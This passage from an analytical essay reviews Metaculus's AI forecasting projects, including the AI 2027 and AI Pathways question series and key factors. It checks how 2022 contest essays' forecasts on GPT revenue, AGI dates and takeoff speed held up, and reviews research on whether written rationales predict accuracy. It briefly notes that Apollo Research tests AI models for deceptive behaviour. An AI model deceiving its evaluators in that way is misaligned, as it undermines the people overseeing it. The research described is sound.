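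Of the three essays, only Leibowitch's uses an AI question as its main example, and it does so to teach a technique. De Neufville's subject is probably more useful to someone forecasting transformative AI, because there are so few comparable past events, and Erdil had only two to work with.

### Questions about a journalist's articles

For its Understanding AI series, Metaculus wrote questions inspired by the newsletter of the same name, in which the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee explains AI news. Anyone on Metaculus could forecast on them. One reader of the announcement welcomed the "additional rigor" that precise questions would bring to AI journalism.

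The series has seven questions. It is a "question series", a Metaculus category with leaderboards but no prize money or medals, so forecasters had less to gain than in a tournament. Nobody paid them to explain their answers.

This format separates the writing from the forecasting, which a fortified essay combines. Lee could make an argument without giving a probability, and forecasters could give one without responding to Lee's reasoning. If the crowd gave 20% to something an article had presented as likely, a reader would learn that many forecasters disagreed with the article but not which step of its argument they rejected.

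A collaboration with the news site Vox combined writing and forecasting more closely. Each year, writers for Vox's Future Perfect section make predictions for the year ahead and evaluate their previous ones. For 2025, Metaculus invited its users to forecast alongside the writers for a share of $2,500, and Vox was to publish the users' combined predictions. Readers could then compare the two groups' accuracy within about a year, although the predictions weren't only about AI.

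### Testing the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a detailed scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, leading to superintelligence and an arms race between the US and China. In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced a Metaculus series on 12 June 2025 to evaluate the scenario's claims through milestones in AI capabilities, international competition and government oversight. Kokotajlo and his coauthors gave input on the questions, and Metaculus invited users to suggest others.

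The series has 16 questions on Metaculus and, like the Understanding AI series, offers no prize money. Its announcement on the forum LessWrong received no comments, but that is weak evidence of how many people forecast on Metaculus itself.

Breaking a story into milestones makes it much easier to check, but the separate forecasts don't directly give the probability of the whole story. If the crowd gave each of 16 milestones a 90% chance and the milestones were independent, the chance that all of them would happen would be 0.9^16, or about 19%. The real chance would probably be higher, because rapid progress in AI would make several milestones more likely at once. Even so, a scenario can get most of its parts right and still be unlikely to come true as a whole.

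Involving the authors helps because they know which events matter to their story and can stop Metaculus from testing a claim they never made. But they might also steer Metaculus, even unintentionally, towards milestones they feel confident about. Letting anyone suggest questions partly guards against this.

### Two better futures and a prize for comments

In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, used a similar format to try to make some possible futures more concrete. Its AI Pathways project shares only its name and a few people with the 2023 workshop. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios based on interviews with experts. In the first, people get most of the benefits of AGI from powerful but controllable tools that don't act on their own. In the second, called "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups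 develop technologies for coordination and protection.

Metaculus and Foresight turned key milestones from both scenarios into questions and offered $5,000 to the eight people who contributed the best comments on them, an average of $625 each. The prize rewarded analysis, as the 2022 essay contest had, but in much shorter pieces.

Forecasts play a different part here than they do with *AI 2027*. Petrini and Erkers were describing what could happen under certain conditions, so a 5% forecast on a milestone would suggest that the world wasn't on course to meet those conditions, not that they were wrong. To test whether the scenario makes sense, forecasters would have to estimate how likely the milestone is if governments and companies choose that path.

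The announcement drew four comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, two of them from the project itself. One reader was surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred the tool-based future, because in the reader's own survey of forum users only one of 39 had voted to ban AI agents. The project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have answered differently if asked about locking it in forever.

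The same discussion included detailed objections to the d/acc scenario. For example, one commenter pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store the several days' worth of electricity that the scenario's local power networks might need. A single probability on a milestone could reflect that objection, but readers couldn't learn from it what the objection was.

### Key factors

Metaculus has since built this kind of explanation into its question pages. Its first attempt, a feature called Community Insights, covered questions with long comment histories. It used the language model GPT-4 to group similar forecasts and summarise the arguments behind each group. This saved readers from going through hundreds of comments, but the quality of the summaries depended on the comments themselves and on how well GPT-4 represented them. Readers could flag misleading summaries.

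People do more of the work with key factors. A commenter names something that could affect the outcome, such as a pending court ruling, and other users vote on how much it matters. A vote for low impact counts as 2, moderate as 3 and high as 5. Metaculus averages the votes on each factor, then adds the averages for all factors in a comment.

Because the scores of a comment's key factors are added together, a comment with three factors that everybody considers minor scores 6, while a comment with one factor that everybody considers highly important scores 5. This gives commenters some reason to list many small points, even when one large point explains most of the forecast. The effect on the weekly comment ranking is limited, because key factors make up only a fifth of it.

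Six comments win recognition each week, and only votes cast within seven days of posting count. This stops old comments from building an unbeatable lead, but it favours comments that people can appreciate quickly over those that look mistaken at first and prove right years later.

RAND's student contest, on subjects such as coups in Africa and Russia's economy, awarded money for key factors. Six winners shared $3,800 for 24 comments. RAND reports that one student, Bas_, wrote 13 of these, and a cap limited that student's prize to $1,600. The other five winners received $200 per winning comment. Only two of the six were also among the five most accurate forecasters. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that separate prizes can reward good explainers whom an accuracy prize would miss.

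The index, a newer experiment, expresses part of an argument as a formula. Metaculus (2025) gave the example of asking whether the world will be ready for AGI in 2030. "Ready" is too vague for a single question, so Metaculus combines forecasts on several more precise ones. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determines whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index. Someone who thinks safety research matters more than legislation can object to a particular weight, but the weights aren't forecasts, so they can't be proved wrong by any outcome.

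### No second AI essay contest

Metaculus seems not to have run another essay contest about AI since 2022. In November 2026, Metaculus still wrote in its FAQ that it "plans to run" fortified essay contests regularly. Its review of mid-2024 to early February 2025 covers forecasting tournaments, indexes and new site features, but not essays. The AI contest in that review was for people who build forecasting bots, with $30,000 in prizes for the first quarter of 2025.

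The Journal appears to have stopped in 2023 or soon afterwards. Its last AI piece with a firm date is Aldred's report of 16 May 2023, and the Shared Vision essays are from the same year. By late 2025 the main menu on Metaculus linked to *AI 2027* and AI Pathways but not to the Journal. In 2026 the menu had "Top Comments" and a "Comments Feed". In its FAQ, Metaculus continued to invite would-be Journal writers to send a CV, a writing sample and two pitches.

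Metaculus rebuilt its website in 2024 and, according to its *Predictions as Public Works Project*, cut or simplified some less-used features, though it didn't name the Journal among them. Cost may have played a part, since a Journal essay cost at least $350 and most comments cost nothing. Comments also sit next to the forecast they explain, and their authors can respond to news. An essay has more room to connect several forecasts in one argument, as Hobbhahn did with takeoff, which is hard to do in a list of key factors under a single question.

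## How have the essays' forecasts and arguments held up?

By December 2026, events had settled only a few of the forecasts in the contest essays. Most were about developments decades away, and many of the numbers were Metaculus crowd forecasts that the essayists quoted. But readers can already check some of the nearer-term claims, and forecasters have greatly revised their predictions about the distant ones.

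| Claim in 2022 | Whose view | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models take four to five years to earn $1 billion | Crowd | Settled: they earned far more |
| AI gains about seven school grades in three years | Crowd | Settled: it gained more |
| The crowd is too pessimistic about AI programming | AABoyles | Looks right, but the essay gives no figure to score |
| Robots don't win football matches in the next few years | AABoyles | Right so far |
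| Low-bar AGI by 2037 | Crowd | Open; the median is now 2027 |
| High-bar AGI by 2057 | Crowd | Open; the median is now 2030 |
| Superintelligence about six months after low-bar AGI | Crowd | Open; the median is now 28 months |
| Number of AI safety papers by 2031 | Crowd | Open |
| A jump in world growth by about 2062 is unlikely | Erdil | Open |

### What GPT models earned

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil used a crowd forecast to estimate the earnings of OpenAI's GPT language models. The median scenario was $1 billion in customer revenue over four to five years, or a little over $200 million a year. The figure seems to come from the Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*. Hanson, the economist whose growth phases Erdil borrowed for the other winning essay, had bet that the GPT models would earn less than $1 billion before 2025.

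They earned much more. Manifold's *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* lists OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1 billion in August 2023, $2 billion in February 2024 and $3.4 billion in June 2024. Even without counting revenue from before August 2023, the total must have passed $1 billion by about spring 2024. In January 2025, when the Metaculus question had closed but not yet resolved, the crowd gave Hanson a 0.1% chance of being right. By June 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting revenue of $10 billion a year.

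The low forecast had little effect on Erdil's model, which used estimates of $50 billion and $60 billion for the whole AI software industry. Erdil cited the GPT figure mainly to argue that AI models earned somewhat less than companies spent to create them. That was still true of OpenAI in 2024, when it lost about $5 billion.

Revenue data could also test the model itself. With B at 0.5, four times as much investment should produce eight times the yearly gain in revenue. OpenAI's revenue alone grew by about $5 billion a year between August 2023 and June 2025, half of what Erdil had allowed for the entire industry in 2022. But investment rose too, so fast revenue growth doesn't by itself favour a B of 0.5 over a lower value. A test would have to compare revenue gains at several levels of investment, using consistent definitions.

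### The milestones that AABoyles left open

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* had several rows marked "don't know yet". AI's current capabilities are a better guide to those rows than the wording of individual questions, since AI can gain a capability without meeting every criterion in a question.

On academic tests, the crowd doubted that AI would pass a school exam by an early deadline but expected it to pass a much harder one three years later. AABoyles calculated that this implied a gain of about seven grades in three years, and called the prediction radical. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, already did well on exams that American students take at the end of high school. AABoyles had said that failure would be slightly surprising, so this row should probably read "No", with some credit to the crowd. AABoyles's suggestion that such a jump would be a warning of stronger AI coming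 sooner has held up well.

Among the winning essays, the best example of a writer disputing the crowd on a near-term question is about programming. In 2022, AABoyles wrote that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, rarely produced working code for anything complicated, but still thought the crowd's estimate for the next programming milestone was too pessimistic and made a more optimistic forecast. Four years later, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had exploded in usefulness and popularity. Their code worked well enough that customers were paying Anthropic more than $2.5 billion a year for Claude Code within nine months of its release.

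Physical tasks have gone more as AABoyles expected. Robots don't yet beat good human football teams, and a win would have been a "big surprise". Progress on Lego is harder to judge, because assembling a few bricks in a laboratory is much easier than building an unfamiliar set from its instructions.

When AABoyles wrote, the crowd's date for the remaining Montezuma's Revenge question was about two and a half years away, so that date passed in late 2024. The Atari game matters because it is also one of the four tests in the low-bar AGI question.

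### Papers and grants

The figures on safety research are less informative. According to *AI safety and timelines*, researchers produced 560 AI safety papers in the year to 14 January 2022. The crowd expected an annual average of at least twice that over five years, or at least 5,600 papers in total. The author objected that the ten-year forecast was less than twice the five-year one. This objection can't be settled yet, because the ten-year count runs until February 2031 and one of the two questions about Open Philanthropy's grants is about 2030.

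The shorter-term versions of these questions, on papers to 2026 and grants in 2025, can show only how well the crowd predicted the volume of activity. The author warned against treating paper counts as a measure of progress, partly because some safety researchers don't publish their work, and thought money wasn't the main constraint. The essay gives no personal forecast for papers or grants, so the author can't be scored on either.

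### AGI dates that keep moving

The low-bar AGI median, which had dropped from 2043 to 2037 during the contest, kept falling afterwards. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the crowd's forecast in early 2020. That month passed with the question still open. The later medians, on the question that Anthony opened, have stayed one to two years ahead of the calendar:

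| Date of forecast | Median for low-bar AGI | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 14 months |

The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a small share of the roughly 1,800 forecasters that Metaculus lists on the question could have caused the seemingly dramatic swing between June and July 2026. The pattern resembles the one that puzzled AABoyles on the StarCraft question, where the answer always seemed to be seven months away.

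If low-bar AGI arrived in September 2027, the crowd's 2022 forecast could still have been a good one. In April 2022 the crowd gave low-bar AGI more than a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, so September 2027 would fall in roughly the earliest quarter of its forecast. A well-calibrated crowd should see results that early quite often. *AI safety and timelines* predicted AGI before 2037. The crowd has since come to agree, but its agreement doesn't show that the prediction was right.

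Somebody has to put one system through all four tests and report the results, and AI developers have little commercial reason to test their systems on a video game from the 1980s. The fact that the question is still open therefore doesn't show that AI has fallen short of human ability either.

The high-bar median has moved even further, from 2057 to 8 November 2030. The middle half of that forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

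### From six months to 28

The contradiction Hobbhahn pointed out in *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* has almost disappeared. In the essay, the median dates for the two AGI questions were 180 months apart, but one of the takeoff questions put superintelligence only seven months after low-bar AGI. By July 2026, the AGI medians were 38 months apart and the takeoff forecast was 28.1 months. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so the remaining mismatch of about ten months is no reason to think the forecasters are confused.

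The crowd has also moved towards Hobbhahn's tentative conclusion that takeoff would probably not be fast. Its median forecast is now just above the two-year cut-off. The crowd remains very uncertain, with the middle half of its forecast running from eight months to almost ten years.

The change also fits the caution in *AI safety and timelines* that an earlier AGI should mean a slower takeoff. The crowd's forecasts had contradicted this during the contest, but over the following four years they moved AGI another decade earlier and made the gap almost five times as long. Erdil's formula gave 2.6 years if AGI arrived when GWP was at its 2022 level, which is close to the crowd's present figure. The match is partly luck, because Erdil was timing the approach to infinite output and Metaculus asks about superintelligence.

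The essay's practical advice still holds after the change. Two years is still a short time to start alignment research from scratch, and the crowd gives about a one-in-four chance that the wait will be under nine months.

### Has AI supplied the missing factor of 6?

In Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, Erdil started with a 14% chance that the industrial phase of growth would end within two doublings of gross world product, or about 40 years. Erdil wanted evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 before raising that chance to 50%.

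World growth provides no such evidence. Output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2022, much as before. But Erdil had argued that people living shortly before the two earlier transitions would have seen little sign of them. The signs appeared less than half a doubling time in advance, which today means less than ten years. If a transition is coming by 2062 and growth always starts to pick up a full ten years beforehand, Erdil's model gives about a 39% chance that the pickup would be visible by now. Its absence therefore lowers the odds of such a transition by about two fifths at most, and by less if the warning is shorter.

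AI capabilities are evidence in the other direction. Erdil doubted both that a big enough model would reach human-level performance and that such performance would transform the economy. Progress since 2022 has weakened the doubt about performance considerably, but the doubt about the economy much less. One measure of performance, from the evaluator METR, is the length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. In April 2026 he shortened the estimate to four months, which means an eightfold increase each year.

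How far the evidence shifts the odds therefore depends on how likely human-level AI is to transform growth once it exists. Erdil attributed 65% of the chance of a transition to AI, or about 9 of the 14 percentage points. Suppose that the evidence since 2022 has raised the chance of human-level AI by 2062 to 90%, and leave Erdil's allowance for other technologies unchanged. The results are:

| Chance that human-level AI sets off a transition by 2062 | Chance of human-level AI by 2062 that Erdil's 14% implied | New chance of a transition | Bayes factor |
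|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 27% | 2 |
| 50% | 18% | 48% | 6 |
| 75% | 12% | 69% | 14 |

The assumed 90% isn't extreme, given that the crowd's high-bar forecast puts about a 75% chance on a date before October 2036. The chance in the left-hand column is much harder to estimate. On another Metaculus question, 35 forecasters predicted world growth five years after AGI, with a median of 7.4% a year and a middle half running from 3.4% to 11.6%. Erdil treated growth above 10%, if it lasted, as roughly equivalent to a transition. The forecasters therefore gave growth above 10% a chance of between 25% and 50% after only five years, and if AGI arrives when the crowd expects, growth would have more than 25 further years to reach that rate before 2062.

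The middle row seems the most reasonable. It gives roughly the factor that Erdil asked for, or between 3 and 4 after the largest deduction for the lack of faster growth. So AI progress has probably supplied at least half of the missing factor. "Nowhere close" was defensible in early 2022 but isn't now. The structure of Erdil's argument has held up better than that verdict, because the essay gives its starting probability and the strength of evidence needed to change it, so anyone can redo the calculation.

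### What Erdil and Hobbhahn have said since

Erdil worked on AI forecasts at the research organisation Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil and Besiroglu both expected AGI in 2045 or later. They rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, but were convinced that explosive economic growth would come. According to the programme's summary, the economy would double every year after AGI.

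If the title is a fair guide, they expected AGI around 2055. That is within the 40 years Erdil's calculation covered, so by 2025 Erdil seems to have put roughly even odds on an outcome whose starting probability in the 2022 essay was 14%. Such an update multiplies the odds by about 6. It probably came partly from the growth theory Erdil and Besiroglu had worked out in 2023, and only partly from watching AI improve.

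The new date also undermines the three-month takeoff for which Metaculus' summary of the contest is best remembered. That result assumed a world economy about 90 times as large as in 2022. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be only about two and a half times as large by 2055, and Erdil's formula would then give a takeoff of about 20 months.

Erdil still expects AGI to arrive much later than the crowd does, and to have a far bigger economic effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* helps explain why he expects it so late. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Mechanize and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2022 Erdil similarly doubted that a model's good performance would translate directly into economic change.

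Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and in January 2025 publicly called for detailed safety plans in case AGI arrived within a few years. That is compatible with doubting a fast takeoff, since a slow one can also begin soon. The contest essay had already said that alignment would be just as important in a gradual takeoff, though the danger might be harder to argue for because each system would be only slightly better than the last, with no clear cut-off point.

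### Metaculus's wider record on AI

The essayists relied on the crowd, so its accuracy on other AI questions also matters. Prieto found no overall bias in the tournament behind the contest because errors in different categories offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error could be due to chance.

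Prieto thought this might mean that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. AABoyles's surprises fit that pattern, but the GPT models' revenue goes against it. Prieto also saw weaknesses in the data. For example, some of the computing questions tracked supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and most of the 69 resolved questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

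The forecasts were also too narrow on the low side. When forecasters expected too much progress, the true value fell below the 10th percentile of their forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards fast progress. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that Metaculus had done worse on some AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus responded with an analysis of all 152 AI questions resolved by then, and objected to the claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance".

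The disputed Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A calibrated forecaster would get 0.207 by giving every outcome either a 71% or a 29% chance. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* took the community's score across all subjects, 0.126, from the site's track record page. A calibrated forecaster would get that score with chances of about 85% or 15%. The community's AI forecasts were therefore more accurate than always answering 50%, but much less accurate than its forecasts across all subjects, perhaps because the AI questions were harder.

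More recent results are mixed. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025, made outside Metaculus, and found that the forecasters had overshot, though not by enough to justify much change in their views. Kokotajlo judged that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, but also that coding agents had improved faster than expected in the few months before April 2026. None of these studies covers forecasts over 20 or 30 years. Prieto found that forecasts were no less accurate on questions of about two years than on those of less than a year, but this may not hold over longer periods.

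### Why a few essays can't establish a track record

The essays discussed here contain too few personal forecasts with settled outcomes to show reliably whether their writers predict better than the crowd. If a writer correctly gives each event a 70% chance and the crowd gives it 50%, it takes about 36 independent questions, on average, before the results favour the writer by 20 to 1, and the essays have far fewer. Erdil's three final forecasts in *Hyperbolic takeoff* can't be scored until world growth accelerates, and steven0461's percentages apply only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2050.

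The outcomes aren't independent either. GPT revenue, exam results and programming all turned out well ahead of what many people expected because large language models improved rapidly. A single guess about that improvement in 2022 would therefore make a writer look right or wrong on all three. Over a different four years, the writers who did well might have done badly, and vice versa.

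## Did the essays make the reasoning behind AI forecasts more transparent?

Because so few outcomes are settled, readers have to judge the essays mostly by their reasoning. In December 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published guidance on how authors can make their reasoning easier to judge. He started from the question a reader of any analysis wants answered, "How should I update my view in response to this?"

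Muehlhauser wanted authors to show how well supported each major claim was, but he didn't demand strong evidence for everything. One of his good examples is his own cost estimate. He had told readers that it came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten, so they could give it little weight. He also warned that transparency can take a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell supported one review of a malaria charity with 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought most analysts shouldn't go that far.

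For essays built on forecasts, the guidance suggests four tests:

- Does the author state the assumptions?
- Can a reader trace each number to a dated source?
- Can a reader change an input and recompute the result?
- Does the author say what would change the conclusion?

The recomputation test is a little stricter than Muehlhauser's request that readers have access to the data. The table applies all four tests to *AI safety and timelines* and to the winning essays by Erdil, Hobbhahn and AABoyles.

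| Essay | Assumptions | Dated sources | Recomputing | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperbolic takeoff* | Yes. Erdil gives the equations and a range for each input. | Partly. The investment figures have years and links, but two crowd forecasts have no number. | Mostly. The published ranges reproduce the main result, but not the gradual model. | Partly. Erdil shows how the date of AGI matters, but names no evidence that would move the final forecasts. |
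| *Phase transitions and AGI* | Yes. Erdil names the priors and defends the choice of model. | Partly. The past doublings come from Hanson's paper, but Erdil's forecasts on three questions are missing from the text. | Yes. The lengths of two past phases and the ten doublings so far are enough. | Yes. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 would bring the chance to even. |
| *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* | Yes. Hobbhahn sets a two-year cut-off and treats AGI and transformative AI as nearly the same. | Partly. The medians are in the text, but their only date is "currently". | Partly. A reader can compare newer medians, but Hobbhahn gives no weights for combining them. | Partly. Hobbhahn describes the forecasts one would see if people expected a fast takeoff. |
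| *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* | Yes. AABoyles explains the rule of thumb for surprise. | Mostly not. StarCraft has a date and figures, but most forecasts appear only in charts. | No. Without a threshold for surprise, another person could reach a different tally. | Partly. More surprises would mean earlier AI, but the advice to prepare now doesn't depend on the tally. |
| *AI safety and timelines* | Yes. The author opens with a list of them. | Mostly. The main forecasts date from 10 April 2022, but those on papers and grants have no figures. | Mostly. Three probabilities give the 4% extinction risk, but the rest of the argument is in words. | No. The author says what might avert the danger, not what evidence would make it look smaller. |

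The essays did reveal some of the reasoning behind the forecasts, since a community prediction alone would fail at least three of these tests. They were strongest on stating assumptions and weakest on dating their sources. The essay that dated its forecasts best didn't win a prize, which is unsurprising because Metaculus hadn't told the judges to look for traceable numbers.

None of the five essays follows Muehlhauser's first recommendation, to open with a linked summary of the main conclusions, though *AI safety and timelines* ends with a summary. The authors were better at admitting doubt. In *Phase transitions and AGI*, for example, Erdil told readers not to take the exact shape of the forecasts too seriously, because Metaculus made it difficult to enter a precise distribution.

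An essay can also state an assumption without making it clear to most readers. *Hyperbolic takeoff* bases its three-month takeoff on 90-fold growth of the world economy, but gives that figure only as a mean of 4.5 for a logarithm, which few non-specialists would convert to 90 in their heads.

### What a missing number costs

The four distributions in Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff* give quartiles of about 1, 3 and 11 months for the time from AGI to the singularity, almost exactly what Erdil reported. This match is a strength of the essay, but recomputing Erdil's results also shows that a missing figure can make the reasoning harder to check.

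The one-year median takeoff that Erdil got from "the community's expectations" for the size of the economy is harder to check, because the essay doesn't state those expectations. With Erdil's other inputs, that median requires an economy roughly seven times as large as in 2022, which would take about 65 years at 3% annual growth. But the crowd's median for high-bar AGI was 2057, when the economy would be less than three times as large at that rate. Perhaps the crowd expected faster growth, or Erdil used a different question. A reader can't tell from the essay, and the difference matters because an economy less than three times as large would give a median takeoff of about a year and a half.

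### Forecasts that move after publication

Writers on Metaculus can insert a forecasting question into their text, and several essayists used these questions as citations. Erdil supported one claim with "the Metaculus community forecast on the question below" and called another forecast "quite underconfident", without giving either number. The inserted questions probably displayed both numbers when Erdil submitted the essay.

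According to Metaculus' *Markdown Syntax*, the site displays an inserted question as "an interactive embed". This live panel updates with the question instead of preserving what the writer saw. Neither the guide nor christian's (2023) announcement, *Now You Can Share & Embed All Question Types*, describes a way to fix the panel to a date, though the announcement describes options for its colour theme, height and width. Contestants couldn't edit their essays, so they couldn't revise their arguments as the embedded evidence changed.

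For example, Erdil remarked in 2022 that the crowd's forecast was underconfident, meaning that it spread probability too widely. A reader in 2026 can't judge that remark if the crowd has since changed its range. If the range has narrowed, the reader will see a confident forecast beside a complaint that it isn't confident enough, and if it has widened, Erdil will seem more obviously right than he did in 2022.

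Readers may still be able to find the old forecasts. In September 2024, the page for Barnett's question on growth after human-level AI had a graph that could show the past day, week, two months or the question's whole history. A reader who knows when an essayist was writing can look for the forecast from that time on such a graph. But the word "currently" in an essay dates a forecast only roughly, and the low-bar AGI median fell by six years while one entrant was writing.

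Hobbhahn's essay lacks dates, but it remains informative because Hobbhahn wrote the medians into the text. Readers can still see that the crowd once gave 70% on Barnett's question, even if the panel now shows a different number. By contrast, AABoyles disputed the crowd's forecast on a programming milestone but gave neither the crowd's number nor a personal one.

Writers could avoid the problem with a few extra words, such as "median 2037 on 10 April 2022". They can also upload a picture of the graph, which won't change. The live panel is still useful alongside these because it lets readers compare the old forecast with the new one and enter their own.

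### Explaining your own forecast and explaining the crowd's

A writer who explains a personal forecast shows readers how to adjust it. Erdil, for example, gave AI a 65% chance of causing the next economic phase change because no other known technology seemed likely to. A reader who sees a plausible way for another technology to cause it knows to lower that estimate.

Forecasters' explanations of their own forecasts can be incomplete. When Muehlhauser published probabilities that various animals are conscious, he warned that he had limited insight into why his brain had produced those numbers. People also sometimes choose a number before they find reasons for it.

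Explaining the crowd's forecast is much harder. An essayist can't question hundreds of forecasters, and the median may not have a single explanation. Suppose two people each give a 40% chance that hospitals will let AI prescribe drugs by 2035. One thinks the technology is ready but expects regulators to refuse. The other expects regulators to agree but thinks the technology will make too many mistakes. If a government announces that it will allow AI prescriptions, the first person should raise their forecast a lot, and the second hardly at all. An essayist who attributes the 40% only to doubts about regulators misses the second person's reasoning and will overestimate how much the announcement changes the crowd's forecast.

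In Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, Hobbhahn offered several explanations for the crowd's conflicting answers on takeoff and didn't claim to know which was right. One was that different people had answered the different questions. If so, those who answered all of them should mostly have been consistent. Metaculus could check this with its own data, but Hobbhahn had only the medians and couldn't.

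Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* likewise suggested that a run of impressive AI results might have caused the sudden shift to an earlier predicted date for AGI. The timing fits, but that alone doesn't show that forecasters changed their predictions because of those results.

Comments provide only a little direct evidence of what forecasters think. Barnett's question had 165 forecasters and 38 comments in September 2024. Even if each comment came from a different forecaster and gave a reason, more than three quarters of the forecasters would not have explained their forecasts. Metaculus' question about reaching 2050 without AGI or a major war had 99 forecasters, six comments and no key factors. So an essayist who explains what "Metaculus thinks" is usually guessing at the reasons of people who never gave them.

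### Do good reasons go with good forecasts?

Transparent reasoning would be more valuable if readers could use it to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The largest recent test of this is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, each with a written rationale of at least ten words.

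The researchers listed sixty features of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling, and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. GPT-4o, a language model, scored every rationale from 0 to 2 on each feature, for less than a cent per rationale. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to combine the scores into one measure of quality. They measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by other people on the same question.

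Better rationales tended to accompany better forecasts. The correlation was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters judged over a season, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that rationale quality accounts for about 4% and 26% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because luck has a large effect on any single outcome, since an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten.

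The measure was also much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of their rationales. From the worst group to the third-worst, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose by 0.09 on the Brier scale. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. A reader of fortified essays can therefore reasonably dismiss a forecast with a very poor argument, but has little reason to expect the best-argued of several good essays to have the best forecast.

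In this sample, forecasters who gave reasons beat the recent crowd 43% of the time and did worse 48% of the time, so a written argument is not by itself a reason to prefer a writer to the crowd.

The findings on human judges are the most worrying for an essay contest. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of these rationales for usefulness, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Their average ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the automated measure on the same rationales. Raters strongly favored longer rationales (ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. Over a forecaster's whole season, the human ratings' correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the automated measure.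 In a later, independent set of forecasts, human ratings matched the automated measure for single forecasts but were again weaker at predicting a forecaster's overall accuracy.

These results may not fully apply to the Metaculus contest. The typical rationale was 35 words long and concerned a political or economic event that would be settled within weeks or months. Contest judges read essays of up to 3,000 words about developments decades away, and probably read them more carefully. Still, trained forecasters working from a checklist gave a lot of credit to length, so a prize for insight is weak evidence that an essay's forecasts are accurate.

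Forecasters in the study who regularly wrote rationales did somewhat better than those who wrote few or none, but this may be because they cared more about the tournament and put more work into it. The study therefore can't show whether writing rationales makes people more accurate.

Researchers can vary how much reasoning they ask AI forecasters for and compare the results. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested different prompts on 100 forecasting questions, using two models from 2024. Several prompts that asked for structured reasoning appeared to help, but one of these improved the average score by only 0.009, from about 0.21. A prompt written by a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, appeared to make the forecasts worse. With so many prompts tested, some of these small differences could be due to chance.

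A correct AI forecast can still rest on bad reasoning. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore scores AI forecasters separately on accuracy and on use of evidence, including how many of the key events they identified and how good their sources were. The test also excludes questions whose answers a model may have seen in training. This leaves few right and wrong forecasts to compare for each model, so *WorldReasoner* treats those comparisons as exploratory.

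### Four months of trying to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to testing experimentally whether written reasons change forecasts about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, starting about two months after Metaculus stopped accepting contest essays. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

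The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts and wrote down their reasons alone.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments.
4. Each team read another team's written summary of its forecasts and reasons.

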